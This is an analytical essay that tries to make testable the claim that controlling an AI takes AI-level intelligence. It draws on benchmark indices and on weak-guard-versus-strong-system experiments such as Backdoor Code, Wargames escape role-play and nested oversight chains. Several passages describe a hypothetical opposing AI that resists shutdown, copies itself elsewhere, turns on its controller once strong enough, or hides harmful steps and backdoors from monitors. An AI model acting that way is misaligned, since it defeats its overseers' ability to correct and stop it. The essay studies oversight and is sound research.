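# Operationalizing the claim that controlling an AI requires AI-level intelligence

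## The claim and the parts a test needs

The AI control problem is how to keep an artificial intelligence's effects within limits that people have chosen, even when the AI outperforms people. Researchers usually discuss it in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds them. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) framed the problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Some writers argue that humanity cannot stay in control, because only something about as intelligent as an AI can control it.

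That answer is the parity claim. The controlled system is the AI whose outcomes have to stay within the chosen bounds, and the controller is whatever keeps them there, whether a person, a program, another AI, an organisation or some mixture. No experiment can settle the claim as it stands, because "as intelligent" has no agreed unit. The same two parties would rank differently by chess rating, stock of computer chips and program length.

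### How its holders state it

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, writes that whatever keeps people in control of a superhuman agent must be "smarter or at least as smart" as that agent. The controller is then also a superintelligence, so it needs a controller of its own, and so on without end. He concludes that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones, and that no design for a controllable superintelligence exists.

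Much of his evidence, though, bears on a different claim, that nobody can control an AI completely. One of his proofs is a paradox: an AI ordered to disobey breaks the order whether it obeys or not. He also cites Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has some given property of behaviour. If these results show anything about AI, they apply to controllers of any intelligence, so they give no reason to think a more intelligent controller would do better.

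Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, makes the claim an explicit premise: anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. He defines a superintelligence as more intelligent than every human. If humans solved the control problem, at least one human would therefore be as intelligent as a superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The premise about limiting is not itself a definition, although Rudnick thinks the argument rests on definitions and needs no investigation of the world. He defends the premise as a substantive claim, largely by analogy with chess. He argues that nobody can beat the game-playing program AlphaZero in a fair game without being as good at chess, and he sees controlling a superintelligence as a larger game of the same kind.

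He concedes that a person might beat AlphaZero by taking days over each move while the program had minutes, or by using a stronger computer, but he excludes these cases as cheating. Yet he also says that the only rules in the real world are the laws of physics, and neither kind of cheating breaks them. A controller who builds the box, chooses the starting position and controls the power supply has similar advantages, so the analogy gives the premise little support.

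The claim turns up in less formal places as well. Under Mikhail Samin's *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argued that the only thing that could reliably align an AGI (get it to pursue the goals people intend) is "an equally intelligent AGI". The reader put about 80% confidence on this line of thought, on the ground that people cannot pick out a particular thought inside a neural network the way they can find a faulty line of code. Samin, himself very pessimistic about AI, did not accept the inference. People designed the first rocket capable of reaching the Moon without already having one, he replied, and they might in principle learn enough about some minds smarter than their own to design a safe one. His post is closer to the reader's view on a narrower point: he expects language models below human level to be unable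 to evaluate plans that superhuman AIs generate. (He also calls some problems "alignment-complete", meaning that whoever solves one has essentially solved alignment.)

But simple devices control complicated things every day. A thermostat built around a strip of metal holds the temperature of a building, even though no engineer could fully calculate the building's air currents. Rudnick gives the example of the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which makes an infected ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus can grow out of the body and infect other ants. Researchers found the fungus in the ant's muscles but not in its brain, which suggests that the fungus moves the ant without changing what the ant wants.

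Yampolskiy also gives the example of babies, who get far more capable adults to look after them. He adds that the babies are not in control, which is true by his standard of having the final say. The case is less clear under the broader meaning of control, keeping outcomes within chosen bounds, because a baby gets fed and kept warm but can hardly have chosen those bounds.

### The claim as a schema

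With its gaps marked, the parity claim has this form:

*For every controlled system S in a class K, and every controller C: if C keeps the outcome inside a set G with probability at least 1 − ε, then m(C) ≥ k · m(S).*

"Keeps" has to mean that without C the outcome would leave G more often. Otherwise a paperweight lying beside a harmless machine would count as its controller. The claim is universal, so a single pair refutes it if the controller succeeds with a score below k · m(S). Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, made the same point against people who declare safe AI impossible, since theirs is a claim about every possible approach.

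The class K specifies which systems the claim covers. Rudnick admits that the fungus refutes the claim for all agents, so he restricts it to superintelligences. He does not claim to know why superintelligences should differ from ants in this respect, but suggests that once a system's intelligence passes some threshold, less intelligent agents may be unable to impose limits on it. Yampolskiy restricts his analysis to superintelligence that improves itself repeatedly, and he grants that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable because someone can verify its source code. He picks the hardest case because a solution there would carry over to the easier ones. However, a proof that nobody can control the hardest case would not show that the easier ones are uncontrollable.

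G is the set of acceptable outcomes, and a version of the claim could easily be false for one G and true for another. In Yampolskiy's example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that a workout would do the passenger good. A brake and a wire are enough to enforce explicit control, but enforcing delegated control requires a sound view of what is good for the passenger. To match the problem Yampolskiy set, G must also include some benefit, since otherwise not building the machine would satisfy it.

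The number ε is the probability of failure that the speaker will tolerate. Yampolskiy in effect sets it at zero, since he holds that safety cannot be partial when human existence is at stake. He also wants control to last "indefinitely". These requirements are hard for any controller to meet, however intelligent it is. A controller with an independent 1% chance of failing each day has about a 2.6% chance of lasting a year without failure (0.99 to the power 365), and any constant failure rate above zero makes failure certain over unlimited time. If no controller at all can meet the standard, the schema is true only because its "if" condition is never met, and it carries no information about intelligence. A version worth testing needs an ε above zero and a stated period.

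The measure m turns "intelligent" into a number. Candidates include scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), computing resources, the complexity of a model, the ability to predict the controlled system, and success at control itself. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which sets a lower limit on a regulator's range of responses, applies to the complexity measure. Any measure has to give a value for both the controller and the system it controls, which is hard when one of them is as simple as a thermostat.

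The ratio k sets how close the controller must be to the AI's level. "At least as smart" means k = 1. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, make a more cautious claim, that people may have almost no chance of controlling an AGI if it is far more intelligent than they are and wants to get out. That amounts to a k somewhere below 1. The difference matters a good deal once controllers form a chain. At k = 1, people can never control anything above their own level, however many controllers they put in between. At k = 0.8, the claim allows them to control a system with 1.25 times their score, which may in turn control one with 1.25 times its own, and after ten links the chain reaches about 9.3 times the human score.

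The claim allows for such a chain but doesn't guarantee that it works. If each of the ten links independently fails 1% of the time, all ten hold about 90% of the time. The essay that Samin was answering relied on a chain like this, with each generation of controllable AIs helping to control the next.

Multiplying by k also assumes that the scale has a true zero. Elo ratings, which chess federations fit to wins and losses, have no true zero. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating leaves every prediction unchanged. But it raises a 1,200-rated player from 75% of a 1,600-rated opponent's rating to about 85%. On such a scale, the claim must use a difference instead of a ratio: m(S) − m(C) ≤ d. The controlled system's score minus the controller's is called the capability gap. The ratio form with k = 1 is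 equivalent to the difference form with d = 0, and both depend only on the ranking.

### Two choices the formula leaves out

One part is the controlled system's attitude to its controller. A cooperative system acts to raise the chance of an outcome inside G, an opposing system acts to lower it, and an indifferent system acts without regard to G, as the weather does towards a thermostat's target temperature. If the system is opposing, the controller has to bring that chance to at least 1 − ε even when S does the worst it can, whereas a controller with a cooperative system benefits from the best S can do.

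Everitt and Hutter's second condition is that the AGI is trying to escape. They say that designers decide an AGI's goals, and that greater intelligence is no threat in a system that strives only to help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Yampolskiy also quotes, puts the chance of controlling a superintelligence from outer space at roughly zero, but adds that people will be designing the machine themselves. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but expects the first AGI to come from developers who did not design it with safety in mind.

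Rudnick considers the objection to his premise that a superintelligence might agree to a limit people ask for, in which case people would have limited something more intelligent than themselves. He answers that such control is insignificant because a real solution must keep limiting the AI for as long as it exists. This lengthens the period over which outcomes must stay in G. Perhaps the period should be that long, but with this answer he gives up the claim for any shorter one.

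Attitudes can also change. A system with almost any goal has some reason to stay switched on, so it may ignore its controller until she tries to switch it off, and then oppose her. It may also cooperate until it is strong enough to stop, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Good behavior throughout a test therefore does not establish which kind of system was tested.

The formula also leaves open the direction of the claim. As written, it makes parity necessary for control. The converse makes parity sufficient, so that anything that reaches parity will succeed. Yampolskiy asserts the first when he requires a controller at least as smart as the system, and something close to the second when he writes that whoever is more intelligent will be in control. Different evidence counts against each. A thermostat or a fungus counts against necessity, and a game that Rudnick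 describes counts against sufficiency. In the game, one person plays a superintelligence confined to a text channel, and another plays a gatekeeper who earns $10 for not letting it out. Yudkowsky played the confined AI twice and got out both times.

Rudnick uses the result to argue that a superintelligence could escape too. But both players were human, so control failed even though the controller was roughly as intelligent as the player it was guarding. Two games, won by arguments that Yudkowsky has not explained, are weak evidence about AI, but they are still some evidence against the view that equal intelligence is enough for control.

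### Falsifiable, trivial and circular versions

A version of the claim is falsifiable if some obtainable observation or proof would contradict it. For example, "Nobody can keep a chess program's power consumption under 50 watts without matching its chess rating" is falsifiable. It is also false, because an electrician who has never learned chess can do it with a current limiter.

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific statement in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, though no number of white swans can prove it. Popper also pointed out that a statement that something exists, with no place or date given, cannot be refuted, because nobody can search everywhere forever. Yampolskiy's prediction that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail consists of one such statement for each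 mechanism, and if a security system has not failed yet, he says to wait longer. Popper also distrusted repairs to a theory after a counterexample, unless they made the theory easier to test. Rudnick's restriction to superintelligences makes the claim much harder to test, because it moves from a class with plenty of observable members to one with no agreed members. The narrower claim may still be true.

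A version of the claim is trivial if its terms are so loose that no observation could change whether it holds. Suppose someone says that a controller needs k times the intelligence of the system it controls, but doesn't specify k. If a controller with an intelligence score of 2 then controls a system with a score of 200, the speaker can reply that k must be 0.01, because some value of k fits any two scores above zero.

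In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people measure it. By this standard, the length someone finds by laying a rod end to end along an object is a different concept from the distance to a star, which astronomers find from the angles at which light arrives. Philosophers have found this too severe as a theory of meaning, but it is useful here. Answering benchmark questions, counting arithmetic operations per second and predicting another system's next move are different operations, so the parity claim is several claims. Evidence for one supports another only if someone shows that the two measures rise and fall together.

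A version of the claim is circular if its measure of intelligence already includes success at control. For example, if m ranks two parties by which of them gets its way against the other, every controller outranks what it controls by definition, even a thermostat controlling a building.

Bridgman's discipline does not prevent this, since seeing who gets their way is a definite operation. Psychologists also check construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users say it measures. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that when no single criterion defines a quality, as with anxiety, trust in a test of it should come from a network of predictions about how its scores relate to other things that theory connects to the quality. By that standard, a measure that predicts only who controls whom is measuring control, so a measure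 of intelligence should also predict something else, such as how well each party handles unfamiliar problems.

### A power switch and an idle machine

In a hypothetical case, a person with no technical training must make sure that a machine does not run between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. The machine outscores her on every test anyone has devised. It is powered on but idle, waiting for jobs, and does not interfere with the wall switch beside it.

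Let K be all AI systems, and let G be the outcomes in which the machine is not running anywhere overnight. Set the allowed failure rate, ε, at one night in a thousand over a year, to cover a forgotten evening or a faulty switch. Let m be the score on any of the tests, and let k = 1. Suppose an operator turns the machine off at six each evening and succeeds on at least 999 nights in every thousand. It would keep running without her, so she causes the outcome. She scores lower than the machine, so she controls it without parity, and the parity claim for all systems is false.

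Replacing her with a plug-in timer strengthens the refutation. The timer scores zero on any test that the machine can take, so the claim fails for every k above zero. But someone had to set the timer, and whether that person's intelligence counts toward the timer's score depends on where the controller's boundary lies.

If the machine opposes her and everything else stays the same, then before six it might talk her out of turning it off, persuade somebody else to guard the switch, or copy itself to a computer in another city. Once it has copied itself, turning off the original no longer keeps the outcome inside G. Writers have raised each kind of worry. Yampolskiy collects warnings that a learning system could come to disable its own off button. Rudnick reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts anyone could effectively punish an AI that can back itself up in many places.

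If the machine tries to stop her, whether she still succeeds on 999 nights in a thousand depends on whether it has a network connection, how long it has to prepare, and whether she reads what it writes. None of these mattered when the machine was idle. She may well succeed if the machine is in a locked room with no network cable, but she may not if it has a network connection and a week's notice. Either result would be evidence about the claim for opposing systems. The idle case provides no such evidence because the machine never tried to stop her.

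The example is also easy because its G covers only the night, when the machine has nothing to do. If G also required the machine to work well during the day, she would have to tell good work from bad, and the switch would help only if she knew when to use it.

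## Equal scores on benchmarks

Researchers usually compare AI systems by benchmark scores, so these are an obvious choice for the measure m. But a controller can match a controlled system on benchmarks in more than one sense.

Overall-score parity uses a single number, θ, for each party. A successful controller must satisfy θ(C) ≥ θ(S) − d, where d is the largest capability gap the speaker allows. Every-ability parity uses a list of abilities, such as arithmetic, coding and working out what other people intend, and requires aᵢ(C) ≥ aᵢ(S) for every ability i. Task-specific parity requires this only for the set T of abilities that the control task uses.

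Every-ability parity is the hardest for a controller to meet, because any controller that meets it also meets task-specific parity, as well as overall-score parity if θ is an average with no negative weights. The claim that control requires every-ability parity is therefore the easiest to refute, since it fails if a controller succeeds while scoring lower than the AI it controls on just one ability.

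### How an index combines scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who started with 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability θ and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then looked for the values at which this formula best reproduced the scores:

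*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A small difference in capability changes the score more when the slope is steeper. Because Epoch places every model and benchmark on the same scale, it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

As with Elo ratings, only differences between scores on this scale are meaningful, so Epoch AI had to choose the zero and the unit. It did so by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) to 150. In Epoch's September 2026 figures, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 167.

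Elo-type ratings are calculated from the results of contests instead of test scores. The chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R is the rating. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for games in which one model guards another. The best-known AI ratings, however, come from people voting on which of two models did better. On WebDev Arena, where the models build websites, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists Astra at 1,797 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,762. By the standard formula, voters should prefer Astra's site about 55% of the time.

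### What a gap of 17 points means

Suppose GPT-5 has to control Astra, which is 17 ECI points more capable. Before Epoch rescaled the scores, Ho and colleagues reported 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That difference of 0.84 corresponds to 20 ECI points, so 17 points correspond to roughly 0.71 on the original scale. If GPT-5 scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, Astra should score about 67%. With a slope of 3, it should score about 89%.

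Epoch says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. If the relationship still holds, Astra can handle tasks about ten times as long as GPT-5 can.

Neither translation gives the probability that GPT-5 keeps Astra's outcomes inside G. The formula has one number for the model and two for the test, but none for a second party. GPT-5 needs hardly any skill to block every message from Astra that isn't a whole number between 1 and 10. But if it has to read long plans that Astra has written and approve the safe ones, an opposing Astra could hide a harmful step in one of them. The gap is 17 points in both cases. Converting it into a chance of control would require running each kind of job with many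 pairs of systems and measuring how success varies with the gap. An Elo rating does give a chance of winning, but only in the contest it comes from, such as getting more votes for a website, which doesn't test control.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define the capability–control gap as what AI systems can do minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale. Whether the gap is widening doesn't by itself show whether control is adequate, since the safeguards may have had plenty of margin and an unchanged gap may already be unsafe.

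Small gaps on the index may not be real. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). If GPT-5.5 Pro controlled Fable 5, nobody could tell whether it had done so despite being less capable. A convincing counterexample needs a wider gap, such as the 36 points between Fable 5 and the original GPT-4.

Epoch's table lists only AI models, but a person could get a score by taking four of the benchmarks, the minimum Epoch requires. A plug-in timer would get zero on all of them, and the formula gives exactly zero only when θ is minus infinity. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates a similar capability number to adjust AI prices for quality, avoids this problem by replacing scores of exactly 0 or 1 with 0.001 or 0.999. Either way, the timer ranks below any model that gets some answers right, so it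 remains a counterexample.

### Crossing profiles

You also can't tell from a single score which abilities produced it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported scores for two rival models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra. The averages below are calculated from those scores.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
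|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 53.9% | 41.4% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 61.2% | 65.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 64.8% | 68.1% |
| Average with equal weights | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Average with weights of 10%, 45% and 45% | 62.1% | 64.3% |

Carbon scores 12.5 points higher than Astra on business workflows and a few points lower on coding and science, so neither model matches or beats the other on all three. Carbon has the higher average when the three are weighted equally, but Astra does when business workflows get less than about 23% of the weight and coding and science split the rest equally.

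Suppose one of these models has to control the other. Under strict overall-score parity with equal weights, Carbon could control Astra but not vice versa. The other weights reverse this. Under every-ability parity, neither could control the other. If the job is to review code and coding is the only ability in T, task-specific parity rules out Carbon as the controller but not Astra.

An index's weights are not always visible. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight in their index, even though the models' answers stay the same. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, changed its index twice within about a week in September 2026. Astra scored 61 at its launch, five points below Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026). On the next version, Fable 5.1 led by 57 to 55, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. The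 version after that added tests of business automation and work in a computer terminal, and the two models tied at 53, as Artificial Analysis (2026) also announced. If Astra had been guarding Fable 5.1 all week, strict parity would have ruled out its success under the first version of the index but allowed it under the last.

A model's score also depends on its settings. In one of its listings, Artificial Analysis gives Astra 43 points at the lowest effort setting and 57 at the highest, a difference of 14 points for the same model. Journal du Net reports 64.6% for Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, not the 68.1% in the table, and the lower score would put Astra just behind Carbon. A test of the parity claim therefore has to specify the index version and both models' settings.

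Still, an overall score isn't arbitrary, because abilities tend to rise together. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained about 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Researchers still disagree about whether one number is enough. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares a single index with several separate factors, and finds that tests of the scores' structure and tests of their predictive power give conflicting results for economic benchmarks. The choice of index can also change a study's result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, confirmed one of its hypotheses using Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models'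 answers, but not using Artificial Analysis's index.

Overall scores are least informative about specialized models, and a controller may well be specialized. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model built for programming, has an ECI of 95.6, about the same as LLaMA-7B, a general model roughly a fifth of its size. A model trained only to detect harmful code could likewise have a very low ECI and still be an excellent controller.

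The ability profiles of people and AI also cross, with each better at some things. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on the blog One Useful Thing (2026), Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 almost an AGI but "jagged", because it still falls well behind people in some important areas. If controlling any agent required matching it in every ability, neither people nor Fable 5.2 could control the other. Crossing profiles also fit badly with Yampolskiy's view that whoever is more intelligent will be in control, since it may be that neither side is more intelligent.

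### False parity at the ceiling

Two systems can also look equal because a test is too easy for both. On the benchmark with a slope of 3, GPT-5 should score 50% and Astra 89%. If the questions were easier by 2 units on Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-5 should score 99.8% and Astra 99.97%. The gap in capability is the same, but the scores differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated.

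Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are a recent example of two models that score about equally on one benchmark but not on another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, they scored 94.5% and 93.0%, according to developers' figures that CodingFleet collected. The difference is about three questions, which could easily be chance. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, so GPT-5.5 failed on roughly twice as many problems.

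FrontierMath didn't stay hard for long. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026, and Fable 5 came out in June of the same year. Two future models that both score close to 100% might differ at least as much as Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did. Two models of very different ability can also both score zero on a test that is too hard for them.

When a benchmark is saturated, a weaker controller can score the same as the AI it controls. If that controller succeeds, it is counted as an equal, so its success isn't treated as evidence against the claim that control requires parity. If it fails, the result looks like evidence that parity isn't sufficient, even though there was no parity. Dropping saturated tests helps. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index because of saturation, and *The Price of Intelligence* anchors its scale only on benchmarks where the scores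 of models released after 1 July 2024 have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ceiling by measuring what tasks demand. It provides rubrics for 18 scales with no upper limit. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. A language model reads each question and rates its demand on each scale, from 0 up to "5 or above". For example, a question about where a girl will look for her marble after somebody has moved it without her knowledge might rate 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning.

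The team rated 16,108 questions this way and used them to measure the abilities of 15 language models on the same scales. A model's levels do not depend on which other models took the test. In the team's example, a system has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system should fail because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2.

Task-specific parity compares the controller with the system, but to succeed, the controller only has to meet the demands of the task. Suppose that controlling this system is a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). A controller with abilities (0, 4, 1, 0) meets every demand, so it should succeed. It lacks task-specific parity, because the task uses the third ability, on which the controller has level 1 and the system has level 4.

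Task-specific parity is necessary only if the demands of control rise as fast as the system's own abilities. They don't rise at all for the idle machine with a wall switch, but they might rise almost one for one when the job is to judge whether an argument is sound and a system wrote it to mislead. Researchers could check this by using the rubrics to rate the same control job for increasingly capable systems and seeing which demands go up. The ratings take little work to produce. *Scales++* (2025) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, apply 16 of the scales to benchmark questions. But the ratings may predict control less well than they predict test scores, because an opposing system can adapt to its controller, while a benchmark question stays the same whoever answers it.

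### Fixing the list before the trial

Once the speaker has fixed the index, the settings and d, a single controller that succeeds while scoring more than d below the system refutes overall-score parity. If the claim covers AI systems in general, the timer already refutes it. If it covers only opposing systems, refuting it requires a controller and a system whose scores have both been measured, and the system must have really tried to get past the controller. The same evidence refutes every-ability parity, as does any successful controller that is behind the system on even one listed ability, even if the controller's overall score is higher.

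Task-specific parity is falsifiable only if T is fixed in advance. Suppose a controller succeeds although it is worse than the system at coding and mathematics. A defender of the claim can reply that the job depended instead on noticing inconsistencies, which the controller did better. On Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales, the defender can make this kind of reply unless the controller was worse on all 18. Even then, the defender can add vigilance as a nineteenth ability and cite the controller's success as proof that it is more vigilant than the system. The claim is then circular, because success at control determines which abilities count as intelligence.

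This can be fixed by settling the list before anyone knows who succeeded. For example, the job might be to approve or block each change that a system proposes to a program, letting through at most one harmful change in a thousand over a month. Raters who know nothing about either party apply the rubrics to the job, and T is the list of scales on which the job rates 3 or higher. The raters must use the levels written in the rubrics, because answering "as much as the system has" would assume the parity claim.

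The experimenters then measure both parties on T, using questions unrelated to the job, and publish the results before the first trial. Suppose T consists of logical reasoning and knowledge of formal sciences. If a controller at level 3 on both can control an opposing system at level 5 on both without exceeding the agreed failure rate, task-specific parity is false for that job. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity could serve as a rougher list if the experimenters choose among them beforehand. They can use a surprising result to draw up a better list, but they have to test the new list on pairs whose results they haven't seen.

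## Experiments in which weaker models check stronger ones

Some researchers have already tested weaker controllers against stronger systems and recorded a general score for both. In early 2025, Engels and colleagues at MIT had 14 language models play four games in which a controller, called the Guard, tries to stop the controlled system, called Houdini, from achieving its goal. Almost every model played both roles against every other model.

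Each model's general rating came from Chatbot Arena. The team also used the game results to fit two Elo ratings for each model in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. If a game favours neither role and skill at it rises point for point with the general rating, a Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11, or about 9%. The probability can differ in a real game because the game favours one role, or because skill at it rises faster or slower than the general rating.

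### The three-phase curve

The team expected general ability to matter only within a certain range. If g is a model's general rating and E(g) is its rating in one role of a game, their curve is:

*E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁*

*E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂*

*E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂*

Below g₁, a player is too weak for extra general ability to affect its results, like a toddler who loses every game of chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of ability at the game. Above g₂, the player already plays as well as the game allows.

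The same capability gap therefore has different effects on different parts of the curve. Someone who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly will never lose to a superintelligence, so if the job is only to avoid losing, a gap of 1,000 points does no harm. On the sloping part, every point of the gap puts the Guard at a further disadvantage, and α for Houdini's role determines by how much.

To test the curve, the team used a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs that played it. Game ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose for mid-range models, and flattened again once models found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve. The team suggests that Arena ratings may partly reflect what voters like instead of how capable a model is.

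### How the four games differed

In Mafia, five villagers, all Guards, try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. Ratings in both roles rose with general ability, but Guards' ratings rose faster. In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question and the Guard decides who is right. Guards' ratings rose and Houdinis' stayed flat. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects it. Houdinis' ratings rose steeply, while Guards' barely changed. In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model narrates and decides who won. Guards' ratings rose, and Houdinis' were mostly flat.

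With slopes like these, no fixed allowance d can be right for every game, or even for one game over time. Let m_G be the Guard's slope and m_H Houdini's. If both players gain 100 general points, the gap between them stays the same, but the Guard's lead in the game changes by 100 × (m_G − m_H). As both models improve, a gap that a Guard can handle becomes harder to handle in Backdoor Code and easier in Mafia. When Houdini's slope is zero, the Guard's chance of winning depends only on its own rating. The parity claim has the wrong form for such a game, because the Guard needs a certain level of ability however capable Houdini is.

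However, the flat slopes may be due more to the design of the games than to the nature of oversight. In Debate, the two Houdinis argue against each other, so gains in persuasiveness tend to cancel out. In Wargames, models of all strengths used similar strategies, and the team notes that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

In Backdoor Code, the game that looks worst for weaker controllers, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better at hiding them, since Guards missed working backdoors by strong models about as often as those by weak ones. Even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, and a Guard 274 points behind would win only about 17% of the time in a game that favoured neither side. These Guards did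 much better because Backdoor Code favours the Guard, since a Houdini whose backdoor doesn't work loses before the Guard does anything.

### Chains of overseers

In a chain of controllers, a trusted model checks one slightly more capable than itself. If the check succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and checks a third, and so on up to the target. Each model then needs to be close in capability only to the one it checks, so the first can be much weaker than the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and work out when it helps.

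Let D be the total capability gap, n the number of equal steps, and A the Guard's built-in advantage, meaning its lead in the game when both players have the same general rating. If both slopes are 1, each Guard is D/n points behind in general rating and A points ahead because of the game. All n steps have to succeed, so the chance of success is:

*P(n) = (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^(−n)*

For a total gap of 400 points, the formula gives these results.

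| Guard's built-in advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

With no advantage, splitting the gap in two raises each Guard's chance of winning from 9% to 24%, but both have to win, which happens only 5.8% of the time. More, shorter steps don't help, because even a Guard equal to its opponent wins only half the time, so one step is provably best in this case. With a 400-point advantage, each of two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 57.7% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only about 52% of the time.

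So a chain helps only if a Guard has an advantage over an opponent of its own level. As that advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about one step per 174 points of the gap D.

By the same formula, parity is a poor criterion for control. In an even game, a Guard at parity has a 50% chance of winning, and it would have to be about 800 points ahead of Houdini to reach 99%. If the game gives the Guard a 1,200-point advantage, it can be 400 points behind and still win 99% of the time. The capability a controller needs depends on the tolerated failure rate ε and on how much the situation favours the controller, neither of which is specified in the claim.

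For the four actual games, the team used the slopes it had measured and gave each chain its best number of steps. At a total gap of 400 points, it estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, with lower rates for wider gaps. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so the 51.7% is less impressive than it looks. The team compares AI oversight with aviation, where American rules require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight.

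These rates are also extrapolations. No pair of models in the experiment was 400 points apart, so the team extended straight lines beyond the data and assumed that performance in neither role would reach its ceiling. It also assumed that the steps are independent, which would be wrong if every model in the chain had the same blind spot.

### Verification and capability transfer

A controller can improve a system's output by finding its mistakes or by doing the work itself. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, distinguish these two effects. They formed 48 pairs from 12 openly available models, ranging in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters. In each pair, one model (the generator) answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge, coding or reasoning, and the other (the reviewer) read each answer and either kept or corrected it. Each model in a pair took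 both roles, giving 96 cases.

In the 48 cases where the weaker model reviewed the stronger one's answers, the final answers were significantly worse than the originals in 22 and significantly better in 8. The largest loss was 12 percentage points, when Llama 3.2 3B reviewed code by Qwen3-8B. The final answers were significantly worse in 10 of the 13 cases where the models' accuracies differed by at least 14 points, compared with 12 of the 35 where the gap was smaller.

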